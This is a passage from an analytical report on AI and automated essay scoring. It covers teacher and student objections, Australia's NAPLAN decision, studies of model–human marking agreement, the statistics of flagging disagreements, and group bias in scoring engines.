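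NCTE adds that programs get worse at scoring as essays get longer, which pushes test designers towards shorter tasks. But cheap scoring can also lead to more writing on tests. Texas, for instance, added many more written answers to its tests the year it introduced its scoring engine.

Students also write for human markers. An Estonian pupil who knows that the rubric rewards a "captivating" title will work on the title. NCTE similarly complains that high-stakes writing tests, whoever marks them, leave students no time to discuss and revise their ideas. The extra harm from a scoring program depends on how much the writing it rewards differs from the writing a good reader would reward.

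### Marking is part of what teachers owe students

NCTE holds that people write to communicate with other people. If nobody reads an essay, the student learns that it was not worth writing. This objection would apply even to a program that never made a mistake.

Teachers also learn from marking. In *Perelman Response to Maryland re PARCC machine scoring* (2016), Perelman recommends that teachers score state essays themselves rather than leaving the work to Pearson or ETS. He accepts that this costs more but considers it some of the best training an English teacher can get. NCTE prefers to have teams of teachers score portfolios, which are collections of a student's writing over time. It claims that portfolios would cost a fraction of what new machine-scored tests would, but gives no estimate for either.

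More recently, researchers on OpRaise, the Cambridge project on AI marking of psychology essays, held nine focus groups with 14 staff and 11 students from three British universities. ai@cam reports that some students would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. The researchers describe marking as part of a "social contract", in which students put effort into their work and staff engage with their thinking. One student said that if someone worked hard on an essay and got bad feedback from AI, it might feel as if nobody "of importance" had received the essay.

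The participants could not easily tell human feedback from AI feedback of the same length, so the quality of the AI feedback was not their main objection. Some thought a name like "specialised marking tool" would inspire more confidence than "AI marking". Staff and students wanted a person to decide the final mark, but they did not object to every use of AI. The project's advisers, for instance, saw value in using it to find marks that a person should check again.

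Twenty-five volunteers from one subject cannot show how common these views are. The argument about teachers' duties is also strongest for university coursework, because the marker often knows the student. In a national exam, a stranger marks an anonymous script and usually returns only a number, so there is less of a relationship to lose. Teachers still benefit from marking, though. In the Australian state of Victoria, training as a marker for the national writing test counts towards the professional development teachers need to stay registered, according to VCAA's *Writing marker information*.

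### Australia's decision on NAPLAN

That test is part of NAPLAN, which Australian pupils take in years 3, 5, 7 and 9. ACARA, the national authority responsible for it, planned to introduce automated essay scoring when the test moved online. ACT Hansard (2016) records that the main attraction was getting results to schools and parents sooner. ACARA based its case on a trial of four scoring engines. UTS's *FACT CHECK* (2020) quotes ACARA's claim that the engines matched human markers even on "creative" criteria such as audience and ideas.

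The New South Wales teachers' union commissioned Perelman to review the trial. He found that it had tested the engines on only 339 essays, too few to tell whether the engines treated language groups fairly, and that all the essays answered one persuasive question. One engine's scores for audience and ideas closely matched the human scores, even though it did not take the essay question into account. The comparison may have been faulty, or the human scores for ideas may have tracked general fluency. Either way, the agreement does not show that the engine could judge ideas.

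Perelman also complained that ACARA never carried out the larger studies it had promised. That seems wrong, or at least out of date, because UTS reports that an engine marked 12,000 persuasive and narrative essays in 2016, with results due in November 2017. ACARA had also planned to study whether automated scoring changed how students wrote and how teachers taught writing, which would have tested the claim that students write for whatever scores them.

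ACARA proposed that in 2018 a person and a program would both mark each online essay. The Educator's *NAPLAN ‘robot-marking’ plan scrapped* quotes a description of the program's score as a comparison meant to prove that the program could mark as well as a person. Rob Stokes, the New South Wales education minister, still called the idea "preposterous". He told The Border Mail that teachers learn from marking, that writing is "deeply personal", and that machine marking beyond multiple-choice questions was an attack on the profession.

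In December 2017, Australia's education ministers decided against automated scoring of the NAPLAN writing test. iTnews' *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans* reports that they were heeding calls from teachers' groups. The ministers' statement, which appears in the NSW Teachers Federation's *Robo-Marking offline…for now* (2018), gives no reasons and leaves room for a change of policy after further research. The decision shows strong opposition to automated scoring, but it is not an official finding that the engines were inaccurate.

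People still mark the writing, and schools wait longer for the results. ACARA (2026) promised preliminary results for every other part of the test by the end of April 2026, but writing results only from June. New Zealand, by contrast, has used automated scoring alongside human marking in its literacy writing assessments since 2025 to return results faster, according to NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*.

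### Three replies

One reply is that human markers are unreliable too. *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing* (Aull, 2024) cites research in which typical markers undervalued essays in non-standard English even when the content was equivalent. This is a fair answer to the petition's charges of inaccuracy and unfairness, since human marks can also be inaccurate and unfair. It does not answer the argument about meaning, because a marker who judges an essay's reasoning too harshly has still read it. It also does not address how students write or what teachers owe them. People in the OpRaise groups tolerated and sometimes welcomed differences between human markers, but were less forgiving of AI.

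Another reply is that language models respond to more than surface features. NCTE was describing engines that counted words and sentences, whereas a language model can check whether an essay on a tax names any drawback of the policy and point to the sentence. This answers much of the argument about meaning, at least for readers who care about what the score responds to rather than whether a machine can truly understand. The answer is incomplete, because OpRaise found that AI marks were still more sensitive than human marks to length and vocabulary. Better models also weaken the argument about how students write, since teaching to a model does less harm if the model rewards sound reasoning, but they don't help a student who wants a teacher to have read the essay.

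Supporters of using the program's score only as a check reply that a person still decides the mark. This largely answers the argument about how students write. Perelman's point about two audiences depends on the program supplying half the score. When the program is only a check, an essay that scores well only with the program gains nothing. A person also reads every essay, which meets much of the teachers' obligation to students, although fewer teachers get the experience of second marking.

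Using the program's score only as a check limits the harm from the program's mistakes, though it doesn't make the program better at judging meaning. The petition's blanket rejection is therefore hardest to justify for this arrangement and easiest to justify for the one in Texas, where no person read most of the answers. The strongest remaining objection is that a biased program can still skew which marks get a second reading.

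## Whether disagreement finds the wrong marks

Flagging large differences between human and model scores makes sense only if the model doesn't usually make the same serious mistakes as the human marker. A simple description of their errors shows how much depends on this, and several studies from 2026 suggest how far it is true.

### What the difference contains

Write the human score *H* and the model's score *M* as the true score *T* plus an error:

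$$H = T + e_H, \qquad M = T + e_M, \qquad M - H = e_M - e_H$$

Subtracting one score from the other cancels the true score, so the difference contains only the two errors. A gap of 1.5 points can come from the marker, the model, or two smaller errors in opposite directions. Any error the two scores share, such as an extra point for length, also cancels.

In an invented example, the marker's and the model's errors each have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the software flags gaps of more than 1 point between their scores. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85 points, and the software flags 24% of answers. If the marker scores one essay 1.2 points too high, the gap will exceed 1 point unless the model's score is also at least 0.2 points too high, so the software has a 63% chance of flagging the essay.

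If the errors correlate at 0.5, perhaps because polished language affects both scores or because the marker has already seen the model's score, the standard deviation of the difference drops to 0.6, and the software flags only 9.6% of answers. When the marker overrates an essay by 1.2 points, the model overrates it by 0.6 on average, and the catch rate falls to 22%.

The table adds a third case, in which the errors are independent and the model is twice as accurate as the marker. The QWK figures are based on an assumed standard deviation of 1 point for the true scores.

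| Per 1,000 answers | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 | Independent errors, better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged | 239 | 96 | 136 |
| Human scores more than 1 point out | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Of these, flagged | 62 | 23 | 71 |
| Of these, missed | 34 | 73 | 25 |
| Chance of catching a 1.2-point human error | 63% | 22% | 75% |
| QWK between human and model | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

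Flagged answers are more likely to have serious human scoring errors. In the first column, the human score is more than a point from the true score in 26% of flagged answers, compared with about 4% of the others. But most flagged answers have no error that large, and a third of the serious human errors are not flagged.

The second and third columns both have a higher QWK and fewer flags than the first, one because the model is more accurate and the other because it repeats the marker's mistakes. An examining body that chose between these two models on QWK would pick the one that repeats the mistakes, which misses about three times as many wrong marks as the other.

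### Where to set the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more errors and sends more answers to a second person. The next table uses the same example, with both errors at 0.6 points.

| Threshold | Flagged, independent errors | 1.2-point error caught | Flagged, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.2-point error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 56% | 88% | 40% | 59% |
| 1 point | 24% | 63% | 9.6% | 22% |
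| 1.5 points | 7.7% | 31% | 1.2% | 4% |

When errors are independent, halving the disagreement threshold from 1 point to 0.5 adds 317 readings per 1,000 answers and raises the catch rate by 25 percentage points. Whether the extra readings are worthwhile depends on how much a wrong mark harms the candidate. Lowering the threshold works poorly when errors are correlated. A half-point threshold then sends 40% of answers to a second reader but still catches a slightly smaller share of wrong marks than a 1-point threshold does when errors are independent.

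The threshold also has to allow for ordinary differences between qualified markers. *Making a mockery of marking* (Wheadon, 2016) cites Ofqual research on GCSEs and A levels, the main school exams in England, that found a normal spread of 3 marks either way on an 8-mark question, 4 on a 16-mark question and 6 on a 24-mark question. A threshold of 2 marks on the 8-mark question would therefore mostly flag legitimate disagreement. A single percentage for all questions would also work poorly, because 3 marks is 38% of the shortest question and 6 marks is 25% of the longest.

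If the model is consistently lenient, the software catches harsh marking more often than generous marking. If the model in the first example scores half a point too high on average, the software flags 32% of answers. It catches 88% of cases in which the marker is 1.2 points too harsh, but only 31% of those in which the marker is 1.2 points too generous. Subtracting the model's average bias before comparing scores, as Karjus and colleagues propose, removes this imbalance.

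### OpRaise: three models and 761 essays

OpRaise provides some of the best recent evidence on how far models and university markers differ. According to ai@cam, 125 students at three British universities volunteered 761 psychology essays that had received formal marks between 2022 and 2025. The essays came from 87 coursework and exam assignments. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark each essay out of 100.

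The researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions with each model. The versions differed in how much of the rubric they included, whether they included the usual distribution of marks, and whether the model judged the essay as a whole or one criterion at a time. The researchers used a fifth of the essays to pick the best version for each model, then ran that version on all the essays. The table shows how a weighted average of the three models' marks compared with the human marks.

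| University | Essays | Same degree band | Average difference | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 marks | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 marks | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 marks | 0.33 |

The combined models put about 44% of all 761 essays in the same band as the human marker. The results may slightly overstate agreement because they include the essays that the researchers used to choose the instructions.

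The same threshold would create very different amounts of review work at these universities. If the differences between model and human marks follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a ten-mark threshold would flag about one essay in eight at Cambridge and one in three at Manchester Metropolitan. These figures support ai@cam's recommendation that each institution test a model on its own assignments before using it.

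The models agreed with each other much better than with the human markers. Every pair of models had a QWK above 0.74, and at least two of the three gave the same band for more than 99% of essays, although all three did so for only 56%. The models were also consistent when they re-marked 100 essays over five days. GPT-5.4 gave identical marks 84% of the time and the other two at least 98%. Running a model again, or comparing its marks with another model's, would therefore have revealed few of its differences from the human markers.

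One explanation is that the models were close to the true scores and the human marks were noisy, which could account for much of the Cambridge result. The rank correlation between human and model marks there was 0.65, so if the models had tracked the true scores perfectly, about 42% of the variation in human marks (0.65²) would have reflected the quality of the essays. At Manchester Metropolitan the correlation was 0.36, which gives 13% by the same reasoning. Moderated university marks are unlikely to be that noisy, so the models probably shared a good deal of error.

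### Why the best and worst essays get flagged

All three models gave marks closer to the middle than people did. On average, every model gave an essay that a person had marked 75 several marks fewer, and an essay marked 50 several marks more. Human and model marks were about equal in the upper 50s to low 60s. Neither telling the models about the problem nor combining them removed it.

With a pull of this kind, the true score no longer cancels. If *c* is the middle mark and *k* is the share of the true spread that the model keeps, then

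$$M = c + k(T - c) + e_M, \qquad M - H = -(1-k)(T - c) + e_M - e_H$$

The first term of the difference grows as the essay's quality moves further from the average. Suppose *c* is 60, *k* is 0.6 and the threshold is 5 marks. An essay that deserves 75 gets about 69 from the model. If the marker correctly gives it 75, the gap is 6 marks and the software flags it. If the marker wrongly gives it 70, the gap is 1 mark and the software does not flag it. An essay that deserves 45 gets about 51 from the model, so the software flags a correct 45 but not a generous 50. Because the model pulls scores toward the middle, the software flags correct marks and misses human errors in the same direction.

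In the University of Cambridge's account of the project, co-author Alexandru Marcoci says the pattern arises because people are more willing to single out exceptional or weak work. But some of it would appear even with an unbiased model. Essays that a person has marked 75 include more that were marked too high by chance than too low, so any second marker would tend to score them lower.

The spread of the marks suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation. ai@cam gives each model a compression score, where 1.0 means the model's marks are as spread out as the human ones. The scores ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. If they are ratios of standard deviations, a model that always gave the true score would get 0.82 if 67% of the variance in human marks came from differences in true scores, which is plausible. It would get 0.47 only if that share were 22%,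 which seems less plausible.

The OpRaise team suggests using large gaps between model and human marks to pick out work for a person to review, according to the University of Cambridge (2026). That seems reasonable, but the team had only one formal mark per essay, so it could count the large gaps but could not tell how many were human errors.

### Models that are wrong in the same places

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, directly measured the errors that models share. They used 5,003 judgements, each applying one rubric criterion to one text, from public datasets with human labels. Most of the datasets consist of chatbot replies or dialogue, but some contain chemistry answers or learners' essays. They mainly compared three inexpensive language models with Jev, a program that picks a score from a fixed list and writes no explanation.

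Rao and Callison-Burch took the 84 wrong scores about which Jev was most confident, 12 from each of seven datasets, and compared them with the three language models' scores for the same items. Although Jev works very differently from a language model, 242 of the models' 252 scores (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong ones.

Some of that agreement would happen anyway, because harsh models often give the same low score. The researchers estimated how much to expect from how often each model gave the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and human label, which came to 50.3%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. A second program of Jev's type did somewhat better. The language models repeated 86.5% of its confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

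On the learners' essays, QWK averaged 0.38 between models and 0.18 between models and human labels. It was 0.50 between human raters. The human raters put 36.3% of their scores in the top two of five levels, while Jev and the three language models each put at most 4.2% there.

A mark counts as wrong here if it differs from the human label, but the human labels are uncertain. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on texts with several raters, 62 were on texts where the raters had disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions that weren't in the written criteria, which would make every model deviate from the labels in the same way.

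The result is a bigger problem for checking one model with another than for checking a person with a model. If several models make the same mistake and a person doesn't, the human score differs from theirs and the answer gets flagged, but if no person has scored the answer, the models' agreement looks like confirmation. The repeated errors were also most common among Jev's most confident scores, which an exceptions arrangement would accept without a human reading. The same doubt applies to the eight-model rule in the Netresearch study. Taking the median score of several models did not help in this study either, because it was never significantly more accurate than the best single model.

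None of this measures how often a person and a model make the same error. Comparing the model with human labels can't reveal it, because when the model repeats an error in the label, its answer is counted as correct.

### How high QWK can go

The noise in human marks also limits the QWK that any model can reach. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, calculates the limit for essays whose reference mark is the average of two human scores. Let *ρ*<sub>1</sub> be the reliability of one person's scores, meaning the share of their variance that comes from true scores, and let *ρ*<sub>2</sub> be the reliability of the average. If a model's scores have the same mean and spread as the reference marks, then approximately

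$$\text{QWK}_{\text{perfect model}} = \sqrt{\rho_2}, \qquad \text{QWK}_{\text{model as accurate as one person}} = \sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2}$$

In the invented example, the true-score variance is 1 and the error variance is 0.36, so *ρ*<sub>1</sub> is 1 ÷ 1.36, or 0.74. Averaging two scores halves the error variance, so *ρ*<sub>2</sub> is 1 ÷ 1.18, or 0.85. Compared with that average, a perfect model would reach a QWK of 0.92, and a model exactly as error-prone as a person would reach 0.79. Two people would reach only 0.74 with each other. A model can therefore score a higher QWK than two people do without being more accurate than they are, because it is compared with an average, which contains less error than a single person's score.

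Uto estimated these limits for the essays from the 2012 Hewlett competition and for ELLIPSE, a set of learners' essays that Rao and Callison-Burch also used. The figures are averages over the eight questions in the Hewlett set and six writing traits in ELLIPSE.

| QWK | 2012 essays | Learners' essays |
|---|---|---|
| Between two people | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| Limit for a model as accurate as one person | 0.805 | 0.577 |
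| Limit for a perfect model | 0.926 | 0.816 |
| Standard model trained on human scores | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger published model | 0.817 | 0.685 |

The stronger models look better than a single human marker on both sets. Uto cautions that the models' results are not strictly comparable with the limits, because their developers built the reference marks or divided the essays differently. Both models also learned from thousands of human-scored essays, so the result doesn't apply to a language model that has only a rubric.

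The formulas assume that the two human markers' errors are unrelated. Uto notes that if the markers share a bias, even a perfect model would fall short of the calculated limit. A model that had learned the bias could get a higher QWK than one that gave the true scores, but it would be worse at finding wrong marks because it would agree with the markers where their bias led them astray.

### Answers near a grade boundary

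A flag based on the size of the score gap can also miss small errors that change a grade. Kim, Lee and Lee (2026) examined this in *Evaluating the Reliability and Agreement of Rubric-Guided LLM Scoring Versus Human Grading*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, using 930 written answers from three courses at a South Korean university. Two instructors and o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, scored each answer out of 15 on five criteria.

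The model's total typically differed from the instructors' average by 1.6 points, and 95% of the differences lay between about 4.2 points below and 4.0 above. Kim and colleagues consider an institution that tolerates differences of up to 1.5 points. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the model would exceed that tolerance on nearly half the answers. But the two instructors would also differ from each other by more than 1.5 points on about 40% of answers, so that threshold would mostly pick up ordinary variation in marking.

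On one criterion, "quality", the two instructors' scores were unrelated (an intraclass correlation of −0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model's agreement with their average was 0.54, but it is unclear what the average of two unrelated scores measures. Flagging disagreements on that criterion would only add a third person's opinion, so rewriting the criterion would do more good.

The researchers then used 70% of the answers to adjust the model's scores separately for each course, and tested the adjustment on the rest. It cut the average error from 1.62 to 1.22 points. The table shows how often the model's score and the instructors' average score fell on the same side of each of two possible grade boundaries.

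| Boundary | All answers, before | All answers, after | Answers within 1.5 points of the boundary, before | Within 1.5 points, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 87.9% | 90.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| 12 points | 68.3% | 76.2% | 60.8% | 68.8% |

Even after adjustment, the model and the instructors disagreed about the grade on nearly a third of the answers close to the higher boundary. Kim and colleagues recommend sending answers near a boundary to a person, however close the two scores are. This catches answers where both scores are slightly wrong in the same direction, which a rule that flags only scores on opposite sides of the boundary would miss.

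The model's marks in this study were more spread out than the instructors' averaged marks, and it was relatively harsh on weak answers and generous to strong ones. OpRaise found the reverse. Averaging the instructors' scores narrows their spread, which may explain part of the difference, but an examining body can't assume that its model will give marks closer to the middle than human markers do.

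### What No More Marking found in its largest disagreements

Few organisations have checked who was wrong in their large disagreements. No More Marking, a British company that runs writing assessments for schools, has done so on a large scale. In its early trials, it asked a language model for a mark and compared it with the average from a large group of teachers. The company's *Can you find the AI howler?* reports that the model disagreed with the teachers in a significant minority of cases, and that some of its decisions were baffling.

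The company then switched to comparative judgement, in which a judge reads two pieces of writing and picks the better one. Software combines thousands of these choices into a scale. Schools can choose what share of the judgements AI makes, and the company recommends 90%. A disagreement now means a teacher preferred the piece with the lower AI score.

No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that AI scores agreed with 83% of the 133,983 choices teachers made in an assessment of about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 secondary schools. Two teachers agree about 85% of the time. The Research Schools Network reports lower agreement, 77%, in a history trial. The writing scale runs from about 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of about 40. According to the company's figures, the reviewing work shrinks quickly as the threshold rises.

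| Review disagreements of more than | Disagreements to review | Share of teachers' choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 22,913 | 17.1% |
| 15 points | about 11,500 | 8.6% |
| 45 points | about 2,300 | 1.7% |
| 67 points | about 690 | 0.5% |
| 80 points | 324 | 0.24% |

The company reviewed the largest disagreements with its schools and attributed every one to human error. Daisy Christodoulou, its director of education, still said this after 400,000 pieces of writing, according to Eedi's *AI in Education #1*. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou (2026) mentions typical causes such as teachers pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting.

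No More Marking's own help page, *What to do if you spot an AI error*, updated in March 2026, is more qualified. It says that the larger disagreements make up 0.5% to 1% of judgements, and that most are due to human error but a few are real AI errors. The AI sometimes transcribes a child's handwriting as something better than the child wrote. It can also misjudge unusual responses, such as a few words where the task called for an essay.

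This is good evidence that very large gaps can expose careless human decisions. It would be stronger if outsiders had reviewed the decisions without knowing which choice was the AI's. The comparison also favours the AI, because it compares one teacher's click with a score built from many judgements. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, studied human judges of GCSE English essays and concluded that the number of judgements could explain any advantage comparative judgement has over ordinary marking. A single mark from a language model has no such advantage, and in the company's early trials the model was often the one that was wrong.

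The help page also claims that every AI error should show up as a red flag, which marks a script on which the judges disagreed unusually often. But an error that the teachers share won't make them disagree with the AI. Even when the teachers don't share it, AI judges that all make the same mistake will agree with each other, and the recommended mix leaves only about two human judgements per script to contradict them.

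In the summer of 2026 No More Marking piloted a product called Double Marker in 14 schools, on practice GCSE English exams. The AI ranks all the scripts by comparative judgement, and teachers mark a sample against the official mark scheme without seeing the AI's marks. Software then shifts the AI marks to fit the teachers' marks, and flags any teacher's mark that is far from the AI's for a senior marker to settle. The company calls the pilots very successful but publishes no accuracy figures. Fitting the AI marks to the teachers' marks corrects for an AI that is generally too harsh or too lenient. But if all the teachers are too lenient, the adjusted AI marks will be too, and later comparisons won't reveal it.

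### Re-marking answers that nobody flagged

Reviewing flagged answers shows how many flags were useful, but not how many wrong marks went unflagged. In the invented example, about 4% of the unflagged answers have a serious human error if human and model errors are independent, and about 8% if they correlate at 0.5. The flags don't show which case applies, and the correlated case looks better to anyone who counts only flags because it produces fewer of them.

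The remedy is to have qualified people re-mark a random sample of answers without seeing either score or knowing which answers the software flagged. One re-marker is not enough, since that person's errors may be as large as the first marker's, but several markers or a senior panel can estimate the true score more closely. If a panel re-marks 300 unflagged answers and finds serious errors in 15, the rate among all unflagged answers is probably between 3% and 8%. If it finds none, the rate is probably below 1%.

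A random sample that includes flagged answers can also be used to test for errors that the first marker and the model share. Unflagged answers alone aren't enough, because the two scores are close on all of them. If errors are independent and equal in size, each pair among the first marker, the model and a blind re-marker should differ by more than a point equally often, 24% of the time in the example. If the first marker and the model differ that much on only 9.6% of answers, while each differs from the re-marker on 24%, they probably share errors that the re-marker doesn't. The test can't detect a fault common to all three, such as a habit that every marker learned in the same training session.

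Reliability figures should come from the two original blind scores, so the software has to keep both even after an adjudicator overrules one of them. Suppose an analyst instead computes QWK after adjudication and replaces both original scores with the settled score on every flagged answer. In the example with independent errors, QWK rises from 0.74 to about 0.92, although neither the marker nor the model has become more consistent. The adjudicators have removed the large differences, and the 76% of answers without a flag still have the marks they had before. Comparing the model with final marks causes a milder version of the same problem, because some of those marks changed after the model's score raised the flag.

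## Whether the model treats groups of candidates alike, and whether it can be gamed

Subtracting a model's average bias does not help when the model overrates only some candidates, and the usual agreement figures may not reveal the problem. In the invented example from the last section, the marker and the model have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Suppose a tenth of the candidates share a first language, and the model overrates them by half a point and underrates everyone else by about 0.06 points. The average difference between the model's and the marker's scores is then zero, and QWK falls only from 0.735 to 0.728.

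### E-rater and candidates from mainland China

ETS has looked for group differences since the 1990s. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compared human and e-rater scores on the GRE by country, gender and ethnic group. According to the summary in Wendler and Bridgeman's collection, on a six-point scale, issue essays from mainland China averaged 3.29 from human raters and 3.74 from e-rater. The gap was trivial for most other countries. On the argument task, African American candidates averaged 3.3 from human raters and 3.1 from e-rater.

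A later ETS study used essays from 2009 and 2010. These are some of its results for the issue task, with the gap in standard deviations.

| Group | Human average | E-rater average | Gap (e-rater minus human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Korea | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| Taiwan | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| African American | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
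| White | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |

The gap for mainland China is nearly seven times ETS's limit of 0.10 for a subgroup. Bridgeman and his co-authors thought the cause was cultural, because candidates from Taiwan share the language but did not show the same gap. They suggested that coaching schools in mainland China encouraged candidates to memorise long passages of correct, generic English, which human markers penalised as off-topic but e-rater did not. The gap was smaller on the argument task, where memorised passages are harder to use.

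The later study points to a second cause. Candidates from mainland China made more language errors than average, but they also wrote longer essays with more varied vocabulary and more of the parts that e-rater counts as organisation. Five expert markers rescored about 400 of the essays with the largest gaps. The researchers concluded that e-rater gave too much weight to length, too little to language errors and occasionally too little to content. People seemed to apply conditional rules (for example, an essay with no real argument cannot score above 3), whereas e-rater added up weighted features, so length could make up for errors. The two explanations are compatible, since memorised paragraphs also make an essay longer.

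The pattern doesn't hold consistently across other tests. ETS researchers told The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, that e-rater had also tended to inflate TOEFL scores for candidates from Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, but that a newer AI grader had given Asian American students lower marks than people did. An examining body therefore can't rely on an earlier program's audit when it changes models.

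### Language models and first language

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest recent test. Gayed fine-tuned Gemma 3, a language model that anyone can download, on 480 human-scored essays. The model then scored 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006 and 2007, including 1,100 by native speakers of each of 11 languages. The public data include only a low, medium or high band for each essay, so Gayed converted the model's scores to the same bands. The model matched ETS's band on 77.8% of essays, and its QWK was 0.70.

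Agreement was similar for every language, between 75.6% and 79.8%, but the errors went in different directions. When ETS had rated an essay high, the model put it in a lower band 48% of the time for Japanese speakers and 14% of the time for German speakers. When ETS had rated an essay low, the model put it in a higher band 52% of the time for speakers of the four European languages and 34% of the time for Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers.

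The last column below shows how many standard deviations the model's scores for each group were above or below the average for essays in the same ETS band.

| First language | Agreement with ETS's band | Essays ETS rated high | Offset within a band |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 76.5% | 61.2% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 78.4% | 58.4% | +0.29 |
| Spanish | 77.5% | 41.6% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 79.8% | 35.8% | −0.01 |
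| Chinese | 78.5% | 25.0% | −0.23 |
| Arabic | 76.1% | 18.1% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 79.1% | 17.1% | −0.34 |

Gayed ruled out the mix of languages in the training essays as a cause, because Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost equal numbers of them (56 and 52) but had offsets of −0.34 and +0.11. He left two explanations open. The model's scores may depend on features of a first language that the rubric does not cover, which would be bias. Or the bands may be too broad, so that German speakers in the high band mostly deserve a 5 and Japanese speakers a 4.

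The figures fit the second explanation better than Gayed's contrast between European and East Asian languages suggests. Hindi speakers have one of the highest offsets and Arabic speakers one of the lowest. Across all 11 languages, the offset rises with the share of essays that ETS rated high, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. An accurate model would produce this pattern, because groups with many strong writers tend to have stronger essays within each band too, but so would a model that favours the style of the stronger groups. ETS's original half-point scores could help distinguish between these possibilities, but the public data don't include them.

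A different design avoids this difficulty by changing an answer's wording but not its content. Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, built 180 answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, with versions that contained grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. Two models scored all three kinds of altered essay significantly lower, even when told not to penalise style. In mathematics and programming, most differences were not significant. The drops in essay scores ranged from 0.64 to 4.25 standard deviations. The upper figure is implausibly large for a real exam and may reflect how little the scores of the constructed essays varied.

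When a rubric has a criterion for grammar, grammar errors should lower the score for that criterion but not the scores for argument or use of sources. An examining body could test for this before an exam by altering only the grammar in some marked answers, scoring each criterion separately and checking whether the content scores change.

A model may also infer a writer's gender or language background from an essay. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) compared a model's scoring errors with its guesses about these traits. Across the whole dataset, the model made more errors scoring non-native writers when it had correctly identified their language background. That doesn't prove that the identification caused the errors, because essays with many non-native features are easier to identify and may also be harder to score. Gender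 made little difference except on one set of essays.

Published tests on disability and dialect are harder to find. Buzick, Oliveri and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human and Automated Essay Scoring for Prospective Graduate Students*, compared human and automated scores for American college students with and without learning disabilities or ADHD. The study predates today's language models, so it is a poor guide to how they would treat a dyslexic candidate's spelling.

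### What a group bias does to the marks

The harm a group bias does depends on the grading arrangement. In the invented example with a one-point threshold, the model could overrate one group by half a point while the human markers treat everyone alike.

In the check arrangement, software flags 32% of that group's answers, compared with 24% for other candidates. The group may wait longer for results. Its marks also shift slightly, because the model sends the marker's harsh scores for a second reading more often than the generous ones. If the mark after a flag is the average of two human scores, the group's mean mark rises by about 0.05 points. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports that this arrangement prevented an adverse impact on GRE candidates' scores.

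If the model overrates a group by half a point, the group gains about 0.12 points in the averaging arrangement, with the same rule after a flag. In an exceptions arrangement where people mark 28% of answers, as in Texas in 2024, the group gains about 0.36 points, assuming that people mark the same share of every group's answers. Nobody may notice this gain, because most of the group's answers have no human score to compare with the model's. If the model underrates the group by half a point, the group loses the same amounts.

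Subtracting the average bias from every score in the group would be a poor remedy, because a candidate from mainland China who had memorised nothing would lose 0.45 points for what other candidates did.

### Auditing flags and marks by group

An audit compares groups on how often the software flags their answers, whether the model or the human scores them higher, and how the review changes the mark. The table shows three invented groups. The model overrates Group B by half a point, and the first markers underrate Group C by half a point. A panel marked a random sample from each group without seeing the other scores.

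| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 8,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average gap, model minus human | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Answers flagged | 24% | 32% | 32% |
| Flags on which the model is higher | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| Average change in mark after review, all answers | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Human score minus panel score | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Model score minus panel score | 0.0 | +0.5 | 0.0 |

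Across all 10,000 answers, the average gap is 0.1 points, or about 0.09 standard deviations, which is within ETS's overall limit of 0.15. For Groups B and C, the gap is about 0.43 standard deviations, more than four times the subgroup limit.

Groups B and C have the same flag rates, although the model's scores are wrong in one group and the markers' scores are wrong in the other. The change in marks differs only because the second readers in this example do not share the first markers' bias. If they did, Group C's change would also be +0.05, and only the panel's scores would distinguish the two groups.

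Small groups are hard to audit. With 100 double-marked answers, the average gap between model and human scores has a margin of error of about 0.17 points, too wide to test ETS's subgroup limit of about 0.12 points here. Reducing the margin to 0.12 takes about 200 answers. In an exceptions arrangement with a 10% random sample, a group would need around 2,000 candidates to supply that many for one question.

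### When the human marker is biased

Group C is a reason to use a model's score to check the human scores. Human markers have group biases too, such as undervaluing non-standard English, which Aull describes. If two markers share such a bias, the score from a model without it will differ from both of theirs. Ramineni and Williamson treated the gaps on the GRE as possible faults in e-rater, human scoring or both, and found that the structure of the scale strongly influenced how people marked.

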